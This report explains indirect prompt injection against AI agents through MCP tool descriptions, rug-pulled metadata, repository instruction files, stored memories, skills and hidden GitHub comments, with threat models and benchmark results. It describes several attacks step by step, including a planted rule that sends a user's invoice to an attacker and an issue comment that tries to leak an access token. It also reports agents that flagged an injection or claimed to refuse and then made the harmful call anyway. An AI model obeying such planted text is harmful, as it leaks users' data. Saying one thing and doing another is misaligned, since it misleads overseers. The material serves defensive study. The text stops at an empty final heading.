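# Prompt injection through tools and context sources an AI agent can reach but does not call: vendor tests and deployers' threat models

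## How text from tools and other sources reaches an agent

An AI agent is a language model connected to software that lets it act, for example by searching a mailbox, opening a file or running a command. Prompt injection is an attack in which the text an agent reads contains instructions that did not come from its user or its operator (whoever set the system up). The attacker only needs a way to get a sentence into that text, not a password or a bug in the program.

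A language model receives one sequence of tokens (short pieces of text, often a word or part of a word), called its context, and produces more tokens to follow it. The weakness arises because instructions and data sit side by side in that sequence. *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol* (Li and Gao, 2025) describes what four desktop assistants send to a model with each request: a system prompt, which the assistant's developer writes in advance; a list of the available tools; and the conversation so far, including the user's question. The software may keep these in separate fields, but the model receives them joined end to end.

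Developers put markers between the parts of a model's input and train the model to give an operator's words more weight than words from a web page. This helps, but the model learns only a tendency to do so and sometimes fails. Programmers solved a similar problem in databases by sending the command and the user's data separately, so the database never runs the data as a command. Widely used language models offer no such guarantee. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) argues that traditional input validation is ineffective against prompt injection because the attacker exploits the model itself rather than the logic of the application around it.

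In direct prompt injection, the attacker types the text into the system's own input, as when a visitor to a shop's chatbot tells it to disregard the shop's rules. Indirect prompt injection arrives through outside content. For example, an attacker sends an email containing an instruction meant for the recipient's assistant, and the assistant reads it when the recipient asks for a summary of the morning's mail. In this case the user is the victim and may never see the injected text. Hiding the instruction in a tool's description is called tool poisoning.

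### Hosts, clients and servers

Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Its main software kits have close to half a billion downloads a month, according to the project's July release announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026). Downloads are a loose measure of use because automated builds fetch the same package repeatedly. Li and Gao collected 67,057 MCP servers from six public registries, where users look for them.

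The host is the application that runs the agent, such as the code editor Visual Studio Code or Anthropic's Claude Desktop. It connects to tool servers, which are programs that offer tools to the agent. Third parties often write and run these servers. For each server, the host creates an internal connector, called a client, that exchanges messages only with that server. A server can run on the user's machine or someone else's.

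The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) page includes the design principle that servers should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into one another. The host keeps the full history and gathers the text from all its clients, so a description from one server and a result from another can end up in the same context even though the servers are isolated from one another.

### One session from connection to answer

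A session here means one conversation in the host between a user and an agent, with one set of configured servers. Until the revision of 28 July 2026, MCP also had protocol-level sessions, which a client and server could share after an opening handshake. That revision removed both the sessions and the handshake, as the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) page records. Kale (2026) argues in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential* that the change moves security work onto developers. Each request now carries its own protocol version and capabilities, and an open connection does not count as a conversation, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Overview* (2026) page.

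In this example, an assistant has three tool servers, one for email, one for the user's files and one for currency conversion. The user wants the assistant to find an invoice in the mailbox and save it in a folder. The order of events below follows the official Model Context Protocol walkthrough (2026).

The host first connects to the servers in its configuration, which gives the command that starts each local server and the web address of each remote one. Each client may then send a `server/discover` request. The reply lists the protocol versions and features that the server supports. The Model Context Protocol's *Discovery* (2026) page also allows the reply to include "instructions", a plain-language passage on how a model should use the server. A host can put that passage into the system prompt, as the protocol's documentation for C# programmers suggests. The server reports its own name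 and version, and the protocol does not verify them.

The next request is `tools/list`, and the server responds with its tool metadata, which gives each tool's name, description and parameter definitions. The parameters can have descriptions of their own. The currency converter might list a single tool, `convert_currency`, whose description could be one line or five paragraphs. The Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026) page recommends at most 128 characters for a tool's name and gives no limit for its description.

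The host then combines the tools from all the servers into one catalogue and makes it available to the model. The simplest way is to place every tool definition in the context. MCP covers only the exchange between client and server, so each host's developer decides what the model gets to read.

Now the user types the request. The model outputs a tool name and arguments, such as `search_mail` with the word "invoice". The host intercepts this output, may ask the user for approval, and sends a `tools/call` request to the email server. The server runs the search and returns the matching messages, which the host adds to the context. The model reads them, calls a file tool in the same way, and writes its answer, all without calling the converter.

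| Step | Text | Who wrote it | Does a person see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host connects | Command or web address | User or administrator, often copying from a registry | Yes |
| Discovery (optional) | Server's name and usage instructions | Server's developer | Only if the host displays it |
| Host asks for tool list | Names, descriptions, parameter definitions | Server's developer | On a settings page in some hosts |
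| Host fills the context | The same metadata, from several servers | Several developers, unknown to one another | Seldom in full |
| User makes a request | The request, plus the system prompt | User; host's developer | The request yes, the system prompt usually not |
| Model picks a tool | Tool name and arguments | The model | In an approval box, unless auto-run is on |
| Server returns a result | Emails, files, web text | Anyone, including strangers | If the user opens the details |
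| Model answers | The reply | The model | Yes |

Tool metadata goes straight into the context with little scrutiny. Huang and colleagues tested seven MCP clients, by which they mean whole applications, and found that five had no static validation, which checks the metadata itself before the model reads it. Some applications, such as Cline, show tool descriptions on a configuration page during set-up, but users typically do not see the complete text while the agent is working. What they read at set-up can also go out of date, because a server may change its tool list at any time. A host that has subscribed to notices of such changes will typically fetch the new list when notified.

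Approval comes later in the sequence and applies to tool calls. The Model Context Protocol page about tools recommends that a person always be able to deny a call and that the host show the tool's inputs before calling the server. It also recommends making clear which tools the model has. A draft of the specification's front page goes further and requires explicit consent before any tool runs, though it acknowledges that the protocol cannot enforce this.

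Li and Gao report that, in practice, hosts ask for confirmation by default but also offer an auto-run mode, which can cover every tool on every configured server. Huang and colleagues found that users of Claude Desktop and Cline have to scroll sideways in the approval box to read long values in full. They add that people who face many such boxes get into the habit of clicking "Approve". Even if a user reads every box to the end, a host that loads all definitions at the start puts the converter's description in the context before the first box appears. Trail of Bits, a security firm, drew attention to this ordering in its April 2025 post *Jumping the line*.

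### Connected, loaded and invoked

A component is connected when the configuration allows the agent to load or call it in the current session, whether or not a network link is open. It is loaded once some of its text has entered the model's context, and invoked when the agent calls it. An uninvoked component is connected, and perhaps loaded, but the agent does not call it during the task.

In the invoice example, the email and file servers are connected, loaded and invoked. The converter is connected but not invoked. Whether it is loaded depends on the host, and two published sets of instructions lead to different answers for the same three servers.

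The Model Context Protocol guidance for client developers says that loading all tool definitions at the start is fine for a small set of tools. A host that does this puts the converter's full description in the model's context in every conversation, even when nobody mentions money. Once the definitions take up a noticeable share of the context, for example 1% to 5%, the guidance recommends that the host still fetch them all but give the model a search tool to find the ones it needs, rather than loading them all into the context. In the guidance's example, this reduces the tokens used for definitions from about 150,000 to about 2,000.

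Anthropic's kit for building agents has tool search switched on by default, except with some older models and some cloud deployments. The agent receives a summary of the available tools, and a search loads up to five full definitions. On the invoice task, the converter would be connected, but its full definition would most likely stay out of the context. If the summary includes even a tool name chosen by the converter's developer, however, some of the developer's text has entered the context. The search also matches on names and descriptions, so whoever writes a description has some influence over when the definition loads. Once loaded, a definition stays available on later turns until the kit compacts the messages in which the agent found it, so a converter loaded for a question about euros may still be loaded when the user later asks about the invoice.

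Both documents present deferred loading mainly as a way to save tokens and help the model choose the right tool. Any security benefit is a side effect, and a deployer who wants to rely on it has to check what the host actually puts into the context.

An agent can also call a tool without the tool's raw output entering its context. Some hosts let the model write a short program that calls several tools inside a sandbox, a sealed-off environment for running code. The Model Context Protocol guidance gives the example of a script that reads thousands of log entries and files a ticket for each distinct error. The agent has called the logging tool, but only a one-line summary enters its context.

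The same terms apply to any context source, which is anything whose text can enter the context, such as a tool server, a file, a store of memories from earlier conversations, a web page, or an inbox. A stranger who sends an email to the inbox has not connected anything to the agent, but the email's text is loaded as soon as a search returns it.

### What a threat model is

Security engineers write a threat model to decide which defences are worth having. It describes what they are protecting, who might attack it, what the attacker controls, how the attacker could get in, and what the engineers assume is safe. A shopkeeper's threat model might cover the till, a burglar with a crowbar and the back door, and assume that the staff are honest. That would justify a better lock, but the lock wouldn't stop a dishonest employee. A good threat model therefore includes its assumptions in writing, so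 that colleagues can dispute them.

To avoid missing threats, engineers often use STRIDE, a checklist for examining each part of a system for spoofing, tampering, repudiation (someone denying what they did), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A companion scheme, DREAD, scores each threat by damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Huang and colleagues applied both to five parts of an MCP system, from the host to the server that handles authorisation, and listed 57 threats. Tool poisoning scored 46.5 out of 50. Analysts assign such scores by judgement, so the figure is an opinion about severity and does not measure how often attacks succeed.

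Li and Gao's threat model covers an attack that begins after the user has added a malicious server. The attacker controls that server's tool metadata but not the host, the other servers or the model. Li and Gao assume that communication between the parts is secure and that hosts are honest but flawed. Huang and colleagues also start from a malicious or compromised server, but they add the assumption that users tend to approve calls without inspecting them, which makes an approval box a much weaker defence. An organisation that borrows either model should first check whether its own staff fit it.

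For the invoice assistant, the things to protect are the mailbox and the files. One possible attacker is whoever controls the currency converter's server, who may control no more than a paragraph describing the tool. Malicious text can enter when the host loads that description. An organisation that listed its entry points from a log of the tools its agent had called would include the email and file servers but miss the converter.

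## How a tool that is never called can steer an agent

In April 2025, two security companies showed how an attacker could steer an agent through the description of a tool such as a currency converter. Invariant Labs called the attack "tool poisoning". Trail of Bits called it "line jumping" because the agent reads the description before any approval box appears.

*Model Context Protocol has prompt injection security problems* (Willison, 2025) reproduces a simplified version of an early example from Invariant Labs, a tool that adds two numbers. The tool's description instructs the agent to read a private settings file and pass the contents in a spare parameter. The data leaves only if the agent calls the tool, so the theft at least shows up as a call to the attacker's server.

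Invariant Labs' next demonstration did not require that call. It connected an assistant to a server for the messaging service WhatsApp and to a malicious server that offered a "fact of the day" tool. The malicious server later replaced that tool's description with instructions for using WhatsApp's sending tool. An agent that followed them would send the user's message history to the attacker's number through WhatsApp, even if it never called the "fact of the day" tool.

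Trail of Bits wrote a tool description that falsely claimed every command on the user's operating system needed a certain prefix. The prefix would have opened the user's home folder to every account on the machine. The description listed questions for which the model should call the tool and others for which it should apply the prefix rule without calling the tool. Claude Desktop and the other applications the company tried followed the instruction while using other tools.

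*MCP-ITP* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes explicit tool poisoning, in which the agent calls the poisoned tool, from implicit tool poisoning, in which the agent misuses a legitimate tool without ever calling the poisoned one. Many published success rates combine the two.

### One implicit case from start to finish

Suppose the email server in the earlier example, where an assistant has email, file and currency servers, can send messages as well as search them. The currency converter works properly for months, and then its developer turns hostile or somebody takes over the developer's account.

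1. The host fetches the converter's definition along with all the others. After an ordinary sentence about exchange rates, the description now gives a rule about outgoing email: on some pretext, messages have to go to an address that the attacker controls.
2. The host puts this text into the context, next to the email server's own descriptions.
3. The user asks the agent to send an invoice to the accountant.
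4. The model picks the email server's sending tool, which is the right one. When it fills in the recipient, it draws on everything in the context that concerns outgoing email, including the converter's rule.
5. The host passes the call on. The email server receives a well-formed request with the user's own credentials and sends the message to the attacker.

The log contains a single call, to a tool the organisation trusts. A reviewer searching the converter's source code for malicious functions would find none, because the attack is a sentence in English.

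This version changes one value in the call but not the agent's choice of tool. In the other common version, the agent makes a call the user did not ask for, such as reading a private key as a supposed security check before creating a file. Either way, the attacker uses the agent's access to the mailbox or the files, which the converter's own server lacks. *MCPTox* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons why an attacker would prefer this route. Calls to a familiar tool arouse less suspicion, and any limits a host places on new tools do not apply to the old ones.

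### Why approval and separation do not stop it

In the example, an approval box would appear at step 5 and name the email server's sending tool, which the user expects to see. *MCP Tool Poisoning in Agentic AI Frameworks* (Shaikh and Montaruli, 2026) describes the general problem in its discussion of Agno, a code library (framework) for building agents. Agno can ask a person to confirm a call, but the person judges the action without seeing the text that led to it.

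A careful user could still catch the wrong address, depending on what the approval box shows and what the user knows. Li and Gao found that three of the four hosts they studied, all except Cline, show short summaries by default and hide the parameters, so the user learns only that an email was sent. In the WhatsApp demonstration, the approval box in the code editor Cursor showed a short greeting, with the stolen messages out of view to the right. Trail of Bits adds that people tend to use assistants for work at the edge of their expertise. Someone who asks for a shell command because they do not know the right one would have trouble spotting a wrong prefix.

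Refusing a call leaves its cause, the converter's description, in the context, where the model reads it again before the next call.

Separation between servers fails for a different reason. It prevents the converter from reading the mailbox or contacting the email server, but the attack requires neither. As Trail of Bits put it, the malicious server uses the model as a message relay, so the invoice goes to the wrong person even though the servers stay separated.

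Servers can also interfere with one another through their tools' names. Li and Gao set up two servers whose tools shared a name and found that Cursor always ran the tool listed first, even when the model had chosen the other. In that case the agent does call the attacker's tool, but unintentionally. The framework Pydantic AI refuses to register two tools with the same name. Shaikh and Montaruli tested 45 attack scenarios, 14 of which reused a legitimate name, and report that this rule blocked all 14 before they reached a model. The rule would not stop the converter, whose name is unique.

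### Descriptions that change after approval

Security writers call it a rug pull when a server gets a user's approval for a harmless tool description and then replaces it with a malicious one. Invariant Labs' WhatsApp demonstration relied on a rug pull. Willison noted at the time that some applications showed users a tool's description when they first added the tool but did not notify them if the description changed.

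According to Li and Gao, hosts fetch fresh metadata on events such as a restart. Many users also start a local server with a command that downloads the server's newest version from a public package registry each time it runs. An update can therefore reach the model when the user simply opens the application.

Someone other than the original developer can make the change. Li and Gao found 304 listed servers whose developers had renamed their GitHub accounts, leaving the old names free to claim. Anyone who claimed an old name and recreated the project under it would supply the server to every user still fetching it from the old address.

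A host could record each description when the user approves it and compare later versions with the record. Shaikh and Montaruli inspected the code of eleven frameworks and found none that does so. They then filed five reports about this and related weaknesses with four organisations, which rejected all five. The maintainers of MCP's software kit replied that the host's review of tool calls is the protection against changed descriptions. LangChain, whose framework was the most downloaded of those tested, said its library is supposed to pass on exactly what the server supplies. Microsoft, answering for its AutoGen framework, pointed out that the attacker must already control the server and that AutoGen's documentation treats servers as trusted. deepset, which makes the Haystack framework, took a similar view but agreed to explain the consequences in its documentation.

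Each answer is reasonable for the software it concerns, but the first relies on the approval box, which is weak against implicit poisoning because it shows a call to a trusted tool. Microsoft's answer leaves the deployer to decide who vouches for a server and for how long.

### Where tool metadata ranks among instructions

Developers train models to give some messages more authority than others, a ranking they call an instruction hierarchy. *When Context Gets Root* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares four request formats from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google and sorts their message types into three levels: system and developer instructions, then the user's messages, then tool results. According to the paper, OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for model behavior, gives tool outputs no authority to issue instructions by default. The paper adds that Anthropic describes a related ranking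 for Claude but says explicitly that it is not strict.

Their table of message types has no row for tool definitions. A definition enters the context before any tool returns a result, and two documents for programmers show where in the context it appears.

Anthropic's *define tools* explains that when a request includes tools, the API builds a special system prompt from the tool definitions, the programmer's system prompt and some settings. In the published template, the definitions come before the programmer's text. OpenAI's guide to the format of its open-weight gpt-oss models puts function definitions in the developer message. When instructions conflict, the guide gives system messages the highest priority, followed by developer, user, assistant and tool messages. OpenAI modelled the format on the API for its hosted models, whose reference page also gives developer and system instructions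 priority over the user's.

Tool metadata ranks above tool results because of where it is placed, and in the gpt-oss format it also ranks above the user. Neither guide distinguishes between a definition the programmer wrote and one the host copied from a stranger's server. *Many-Tier Instruction Hierarchy in LLM Agents* (2026) identifies the underlying limitation, which is that existing hierarchies assign authority by message type, so all instructions of the same type have equal authority. In principle, a sentence in the converter's description therefore has as much authority as the operator's rules about confidential mail.

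Models could not simply learn to ignore instructions in tool descriptions, because descriptions are supposed to contain them. OpenAI's *o3/o4-mini Function Calling Guide* says a function's description tells the model when and how to use the function. Benign descriptions can also refer to other tools. Shaikh and Montaruli found that at least six of 125 benign descriptions from public servers named a neighbouring tool, for example to recommend it over an older one.

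Placement alone does not determine how much weight a model gives the text. *Your Prompt Is Not the Only Prompt* (2026) tested a related case, the descriptions in an output schema, which sets the format of a model's answer. Models classified items much more accurately when those descriptions defined the categories than when they only listed the labels, so the models were using the text. Moving the same definitions into the system prompt raised accuracy by a further 12.5 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 11.25 for GPT-5.4 with reasoning off. Several other models did about equally well with either placement. The result suggests that only some models discount description fields, though it comes from output schemas rather than tool metadata.

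### Benchmarks of tool poisoning on older models

Most of the models in the published tests are old. The first large test, MCPTox, appeared in August 2025. Wang and colleagues built it from 45 real MCP servers with 353 tools. They report 1,348 test cases in the text, but the three groups in their table add up to 1,497. Li and colleagues, who reused the data, also report 1,497.

In each case Wang and colleagues put one poisoned description into the system prompt beside a real server's tools, gave the model an ordinary request and recorded the tools and parameters it chose. They counted an attack as a success if the model chose a legitimate tool to carry out the hidden instruction. If the model tried to call the poisoned tool, they counted a failure, because the attack was no longer stealthy. Such calls made up 18.9% of the failures, so the success rates understate how often a description changed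 what the model did.

Across 20 model settings, the attacks succeeded in 36.5% of valid responses on average. Model averages ranged from 5.1% for Qwen3-14b with reasoning off to 72.8% for OpenAI's o1-mini. Attacks that altered the call's parameters succeeded most often, at 46.7%, perhaps because the call still matches the user's request and only one value is wrong. Attacks that made the agent call a different tool succeeded 26.7% of the time when the poisoned tool was presented as a background process, and 36.7% when it imitated the function the user had asked for.

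Models rarely recognised the attack. Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused most often, but still in fewer than 3% of cases. Attacks usually failed because the model carried on with the user's request as if the description were not there. Adding stock phrases that demand attention or obedience raised the average success rate by only 2.0 to 2.6 percentage points. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the two phrasings reduced the success rate for altering parameters from 47.7% to 6.4%.

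Wang and colleagues concluded that more capable models are often more vulnerable because they follow instructions better. The evidence is fairly clear within the Qwen3 family, where turning on reasoning raised the attack success rate against the smallest version tested from 14.0% to 41.8%. Newer models from other developers do not fit the pattern.

Li and colleagues ran the 548 cases in which a poisoned tool poses as a background process on 12 model settings. The success rate of the original hand-written descriptions ranged from 4.3% of valid responses on Qwen3-8b with reasoning off to 66.0% on DeepSeek-R1. They then simulated a simple adaptive attacker by having one model rewrite each description over a few rounds while two others scored the drafts. Success rates rose by more than ten percentage points in eight of the 12 settings, but barely changed for DeepSeek-R1 (66.0% to 66.7%) and Gemini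 2.5 Flash. The scoring model was Qwen3-32b throughout, so descriptions tuned on one model worked on others that the attacker had never queried.

The top result, 84.2% on GPT-3.5-turbo, should be read with some caution. Li and colleagues report 48.2% for that model with the hand-written descriptions, whereas Wang and colleagues got between 1.2% and 6.8% for the same type of attack, depending on the phrasing. The cause of this gap is unclear, and the figures for the other models agree far better. The next highest result, 82.9% on o1-mini, is not affected by this discrepancy.

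### Tests with real hosts and real side effects

MCPTox gives a model a prompt and checks which tool call it requests. Li and Gao instead tested models inside four desktop hosts. Three of the hosts ran GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude Desktop ran only Claude Sonnet 4, for ten host-model pairs in total. They ran each attack five times per pair, which is enough to show that an attack can work but not to estimate how often it does.

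In one test, a malicious tool's description contains an instruction to substitute an attacker's address when the agent sends email through a different server. The agent never calls the malicious tool. The attack worked in most settings on Cursor, Windsurf and Cline. Claude Desktop was the only host to block some attempts, but it did so inconsistently. Sometimes it displayed a message that it could not respond to the request, then ran the email tool anyway. In related tests where the agent does call the malicious tool, Gemini 2.5 Pro identified the instructions as abnormal, wrote that it was better to proceed, and followed them.

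Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When the Manual Lies*, ran 32 test cases through Cline in a sandbox, five times each on eight models. They counted an attack as successful only if it left a trace, such as a new file or a network request. The average success rate ranged from 72.3% for Qwen3 32B to 99.7% for GPT-4o. On every model, the agent also completed the user's own request in at least 91.8% of runs, so the user would usually have had no failed task to investigate.

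These rates are higher than those in MCPTox partly because the test design makes attacks easier. Liu and colleagues put many of the instructions into tools that the task itself needs, so the agent encounters the hidden step while doing the task. They did not separate the cases in which the agent never calls the poisoned tool. Their results also bear on changed descriptions, because instructions added to an existing tool succeeded in 95.2% of runs, compared with 82.8% for instructions that came with a new tool. A filter based on the safety model LlamaGuard lowered GPT-4o's rate from 99.7% to 84.4% but did not lower Gemini 2.5 Pro's.

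### Results on models from 2026

In the newest measurement, run on 22–24 July 2026, Shaikh and Montaruli combined 18 models with 45 attack scenarios and 12 set-ups (11 frameworks and OpenAI's plain interface). Each agent had a legitimate server with file and web tools, a malicious server, and a folder containing a planted secret. A separate program recorded any traffic to the attacker's address. Attacks succeeded in 22.9% of the 9,215 runs that produced a verdict.

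The choice of model mattered far more than the choice of framework. Nine of the 12 set-ups scored between 23.4% and 26.1%, while the models ranged from 0.4% for Claude Fable 5 to 49.7% for Amazon Nova Pro. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 1.5%, Claude Sonnet 5 scored 1.9% and GPT-5.5 scored 12.4%. Two slightly older Claude models, Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, scored 12.5% and 14.5%.

Opus 4.8 also explicitly refused 223 times in 530 runs, citing the poisoned description. In MCPTox, Claude 3.7 Sonnet refused under 3% of the time. In four of the ten runs where the attack on Sonnet 5 succeeded, the model identified the text as a prompt injection but then made the harmful call anyway.

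By contrast, Mistral Large 3 was more vulnerable than its predecessor, with 43.7% of attacks succeeding compared with 21.6%. A deployer cannot assume that a newer model resists poisoned descriptions better, or that a bigger one does worse.

Only part of the 22.9% success rate involves tools the agent did not call. In 1,067 of the 2,113 successes, about half, the agent put the attacker's address into a call to one of the malicious server's own tools. In 742, traffic reached the attacker, almost always because the agent had used the legitimate server's web tools. Those 742 runs, about 8% of all scored runs, are the closest to implicit poisoning, though the agent may also have called the poisoned tool.

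The low rates for the best models also need qualification. Shaikh and Montaruli used fixed attacks based on published techniques and did not revise them in response to each model's answers, as an adaptive attacker would. They acknowledge that a model's training data may have included similar attacks. The 0.4% rate for Fable 5 also excludes runs that the provider's content filter stopped before the model answered.

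*WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning* (2026) suggests that models' resistance has improved modestly over time. The paper tests WebMCP, which lets a web page offer tools to a visiting agent, and measures explicit poisoning because it counts calls to the malicious tool. Across the five attack conditions that relied on the wording of tool descriptions, the average success rate was 39% against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and 30% against GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Against Claude Opus 4.6, the success rate was zero in three of those conditions and 50% in another.

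| Test | Models | What counted as a success | Did the agent call the poisoned tool? | Attack success rate, by model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 20 settings, 2025 or older | Model requests the harmful call from a legitimate tool | No | 5.1% to 72.8% of valid responses |
| Li and colleagues, hand-written | 12 settings, 2025 or older | Same | No | 4.3% to 66.0% of valid responses |
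| Li and colleagues, automated | Same 12 | Same | No | 7.4% to 84.2% of valid responses |
| Liu and colleagues | 8, 2025 or older | Trace left in the sandbox | Often | 72.3% to 99.7% of runs |
| Shaikh and Montaruli | 18, including several from 2026 | Harmful call sent, or traffic to the attacker | In at least half the successes | 0.4% to 49.7% of runs |

The rows are not comparable with one another. Attacks on DeepSeek-R1, for example, succeeded in 70.9% of valid responses in Wang and colleagues' tests and 90.0% of runs in Liu and colleagues', but in only 3.6% of runs in Shaikh and Montaruli's. One possible reason for the low rate is that R1 handled Shaikh and Montaruli's tools poorly and so failed at the attacker's task as well as the user's. They did not measure how often each model completed its task without an attack, so readers cannot check this explanation. A low attack success rate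 is best quoted alongside that completion rate.

### Attacks written for results and attacks written for descriptions

Researchers had studied poisoned tool results for longer than poisoned tool descriptions, so Wang and colleagues tested whether the older attacks would also work in descriptions. They took malicious instructions from InjecAgent, a 2024 benchmark that hides them in tool results, and put them into tool descriptions. On Qwen3-8b, these attacks succeeded 0.1% of the time with reasoning on and never with it off. Attacks written for descriptions succeeded 41.8% and 14.0% of the time, respectively, on the same model.

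They offer two explanations. The first is that a tool result is usually the latest thing in the context when the model decides what to do next, while a tool description appears much earlier, among many others. The second is that the InjecAgent instructions are bare commands. Those older attacks didn't need to say when they applied, but an instruction in a description does, because the description is present for the whole session.

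The experiment cannot separate these explanations, because the InjecAgent instructions were in a new position and also lacked a condition for when to act. Rerunning them with such a condition would have helped. The result also comes from a single small model. It still shows that a model can ignore a whole set of attacks in its tool descriptions and remain open to others in the same place.

Tool descriptions and tool results can both carry successful attacks when attackers write for the channel they are using. Li and Gao tested poisoned descriptions and poisoned error messages, which are a kind of tool result, on the same ten pairs of host and model. On average, descriptions got the agent to misuse the host's built-in tools in 84% of runs and other servers' tools in 60%. For error messages, the rates were 96% and 74%. Shaikh and Montaruli found rates of 27.2% for their main class of poisoned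 descriptions and 25.7% for a class that reaches the model by other routes, including tool responses.

Attacks in tool descriptions did not succeed much more often than attacks in error messages, at least on 2025 models, as they should have if models followed the published rankings closely. Error messages may make up for their low rank by being more recent, or models may have learned less of the ranking than the documents imply. Either way, a model's record against poisoned tool results gives deployers only weak evidence of how it will handle poisoned descriptions, even when testers use the same attacks in both places.

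## Files, memories and web pages that load without a tool call

A host can put text other than tool descriptions into a model's context before the agent calls a tool. Coding agents read instruction files from the folder where they start. Many assistants reload notes from earlier conversations. Hosts also load usage notes from tool servers and short descriptions of skill packages, which are folders of instructions for a particular kind of job. A browser agent can receive a list of tools from any page it visits.

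| Source | What makes it load | Who can change the text | How long it lasts | Does the user see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction file in a repository | Starting the agent in that folder or below it | Anyone whose changes reach the repository | Every session, until someone edits the file | On opening the file; some hosts list what they loaded |
| Stored memory | Starting a session | The agent, the user and, indirectly, anyone whose text the agent reads | Every session, until someone deletes the note | Only on looking for it |
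| Skill package | Starting a session loads the description; choosing the skill loads the rest | The skill's author, or anyone who can edit the installed copy | As long as the skill stays installed | On opening its files |
| Server instructions | Connecting to the server, if the host uses them | The server's developer | As long as the server stays connected | Only if the host displays them |
| Web page's tool list | Visiting the page | The site's developers and any outside script on the page | While the page is open, and perhaps longer in the conversation | Not normally |

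### Instruction files in repositories

According to Anthropic's documentation, its coding agent Claude Code launches with certain files already in its context: every file named CLAUDE.md in the folder where the user starts it and in all the folders above. If it finds none, it reads files named AGENTS.md, a format that other coding agents also use. An instruction file in a subfolder loads later, once Claude reads or edits another file there.

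Teams share these files along with their code, so a file's author may be a colleague, an outside contributor whose change a maintainer accepted or, in a newly downloaded project, a stranger. Users can also keep personal rules, which load before the project's rules. According to Anthropic, neither set overrides the other, and Claude may follow either one when they conflict. Claude may therefore follow a stranger's rule instead of the user's own.

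Claude Code users can run a command to list the instruction files in the current session. Claude Code also asks for approval the first time a project's instruction file imports text from outside the working folder, since someone else may have committed the instruction file. The approval dialog does not cover instructions written directly in the project's file.

Claude Code removes most HTML comments from a CLAUDE.md file before loading it. GitHub doesn't show these comments on the formatted page, so a reviewer reading that page would miss an instruction inside one. The comments stay in if Claude later opens the same file with its file-reading tool, so automatic loading is safer than a tool call when instructions are hidden in these comments.

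Malicious instruction files have worked in researchers' tests. The review *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (2026) says that an attacker usually adds a rules file to a repository, and when a developer downloads and opens the repository, the coding editor treats the file as trusted configuration. That description is based on tests in *Your AI, My Shell* (2025), which reports success rates between 66.9% and 84.1% across five development scenarios in the editor Cursor.

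*Beyond the Payload* (2026) found lower attack success rates against newer agents, but it tested files the agent handles as part of its task. When the user plainly asked the agent to set up a project, a poisoned configuration file succeeded in 25.0% of runs against OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5 and 5.6% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. When the user asked it to run tests, a poisoned test file succeeded in 45.0% of runs against Codex and 12.5% against Claude Code. The 2025 tests used different files and attacks as well as different agents, so the lower rates do not establish that newer agents resist instruction files better.

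A stranger's text can also reach an agent by triggering it. Many projects on GitHub run an agent whenever someone opens an issue, which is a bug report or request that anyone with an account can file. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) gives an example from the repository of Google's coding agent, Gemini CLI. An issue from July 2026 looked like an ordinary crash report. A hidden comment, addressed to the project's duplicate-finding agent, described a made-up "maintenance verification mode" and contained an instruction to copy the project's access token to a place from which it could leak.

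Such attacks are rare. Nakibly and Babo searched 142.7 million issues, proposed code changes and comments for text that GitHub hides from people but passes to agents. They found 43 attacks on other people's agents, about one in 3.3 million items, and another four in the README files of two million popular repositories. More than half of the 43 targeted the maintainers' own agents. When the researchers replayed the attacks against five models, the attacks succeeded 19% of the time on one small, fast model. None succeeded after the researchers removed the HTML comments. Their count excludes instructions in plain view and files such as CLAUDE.md.

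Blocking all hidden text would disrupt projects that use it to coordinate their own agents. Two thirds of the hidden messages to agents that Nakibly and Babo found in issues, code changes and comments came from such projects. Their agents use the comments as shared notes, and anyone who can comment can forge one. In ten projects, the notes included records of approvals or skipped checks.

### Stored memories

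Claude Code also keeps notes for itself on things like build commands and the user's preferences. According to Anthropic, up to 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of these notes load at the start of every session. *Claude Code Memory*, a page on a personal website, adds that the notes are plain text files on the user's machine, that longer ones load on demand, and that the user can edit or delete any of them with a command.

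The agent writes its own notes, but they can include information from text that other people wrote. Suppose an attacker emails the invoice assistant from the earlier example to say that the accounts department has a new address, and the assistant saves this as a useful fact. The email drops out of the context when the session ends. The assistant needed a tool call to read the email, but the note loads the next day without one, in the assistant's own words and with no sign that an outsider supplied the information.

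*Mind Your HEARTBEAT!* (Zhang et al., 2026) describes a version of this in which an agent running in the background can pollute its memory without the user noticing. *LivePI* (Zhao, Bhaskar and Dobriban, 2026) cites it among several studies of the open-source assistant OpenClaw.

A bad note is easy to delete once someone finds it, but a user who never looks at the agent's notes will not catch a planted one. *Claude Code Memory* mentions one user whose long-running project had accumulated 61 memory files and another who deletes about 95% of what the agent saves. These are anecdotes from an online discussion, but they suggest that users need to delete unneeded notes regularly.

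### Skills and server instructions

A skill typically consists of a short description and a longer body of instructions, sometimes with scripts. In Claude Code, the body loads when the user invokes the skill or when Claude judges it relevant to the request. Claude needs the descriptions of the available skills already in its context to make that judgement, so even a skill that nobody uses can add a sentence or two of its author's text to the context.

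A skill's body is more dangerous than its description because it is longer and the model treats it as instructions to follow. Choosing a skill differs from calling a tool in a way that matters for logs and approvals, because the model may take in a page of new instructions without changing anything outside the conversation. A host that requires approval only for actions with side effects would therefore not require it when the model chooses a skill.

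An MCP server can send a plain-language passage, called server instructions, when a host connects, and it loads without anyone choosing it. This text is outside the tool list, so an organisation that reviews only tool descriptions will miss it. Shaikh and Montaruli mention two other kinds of server-written text, prompt templates and stored documents (which MCP calls resources). The client has to request those individually, so the host can ask the user first.

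### Tools that web pages publish

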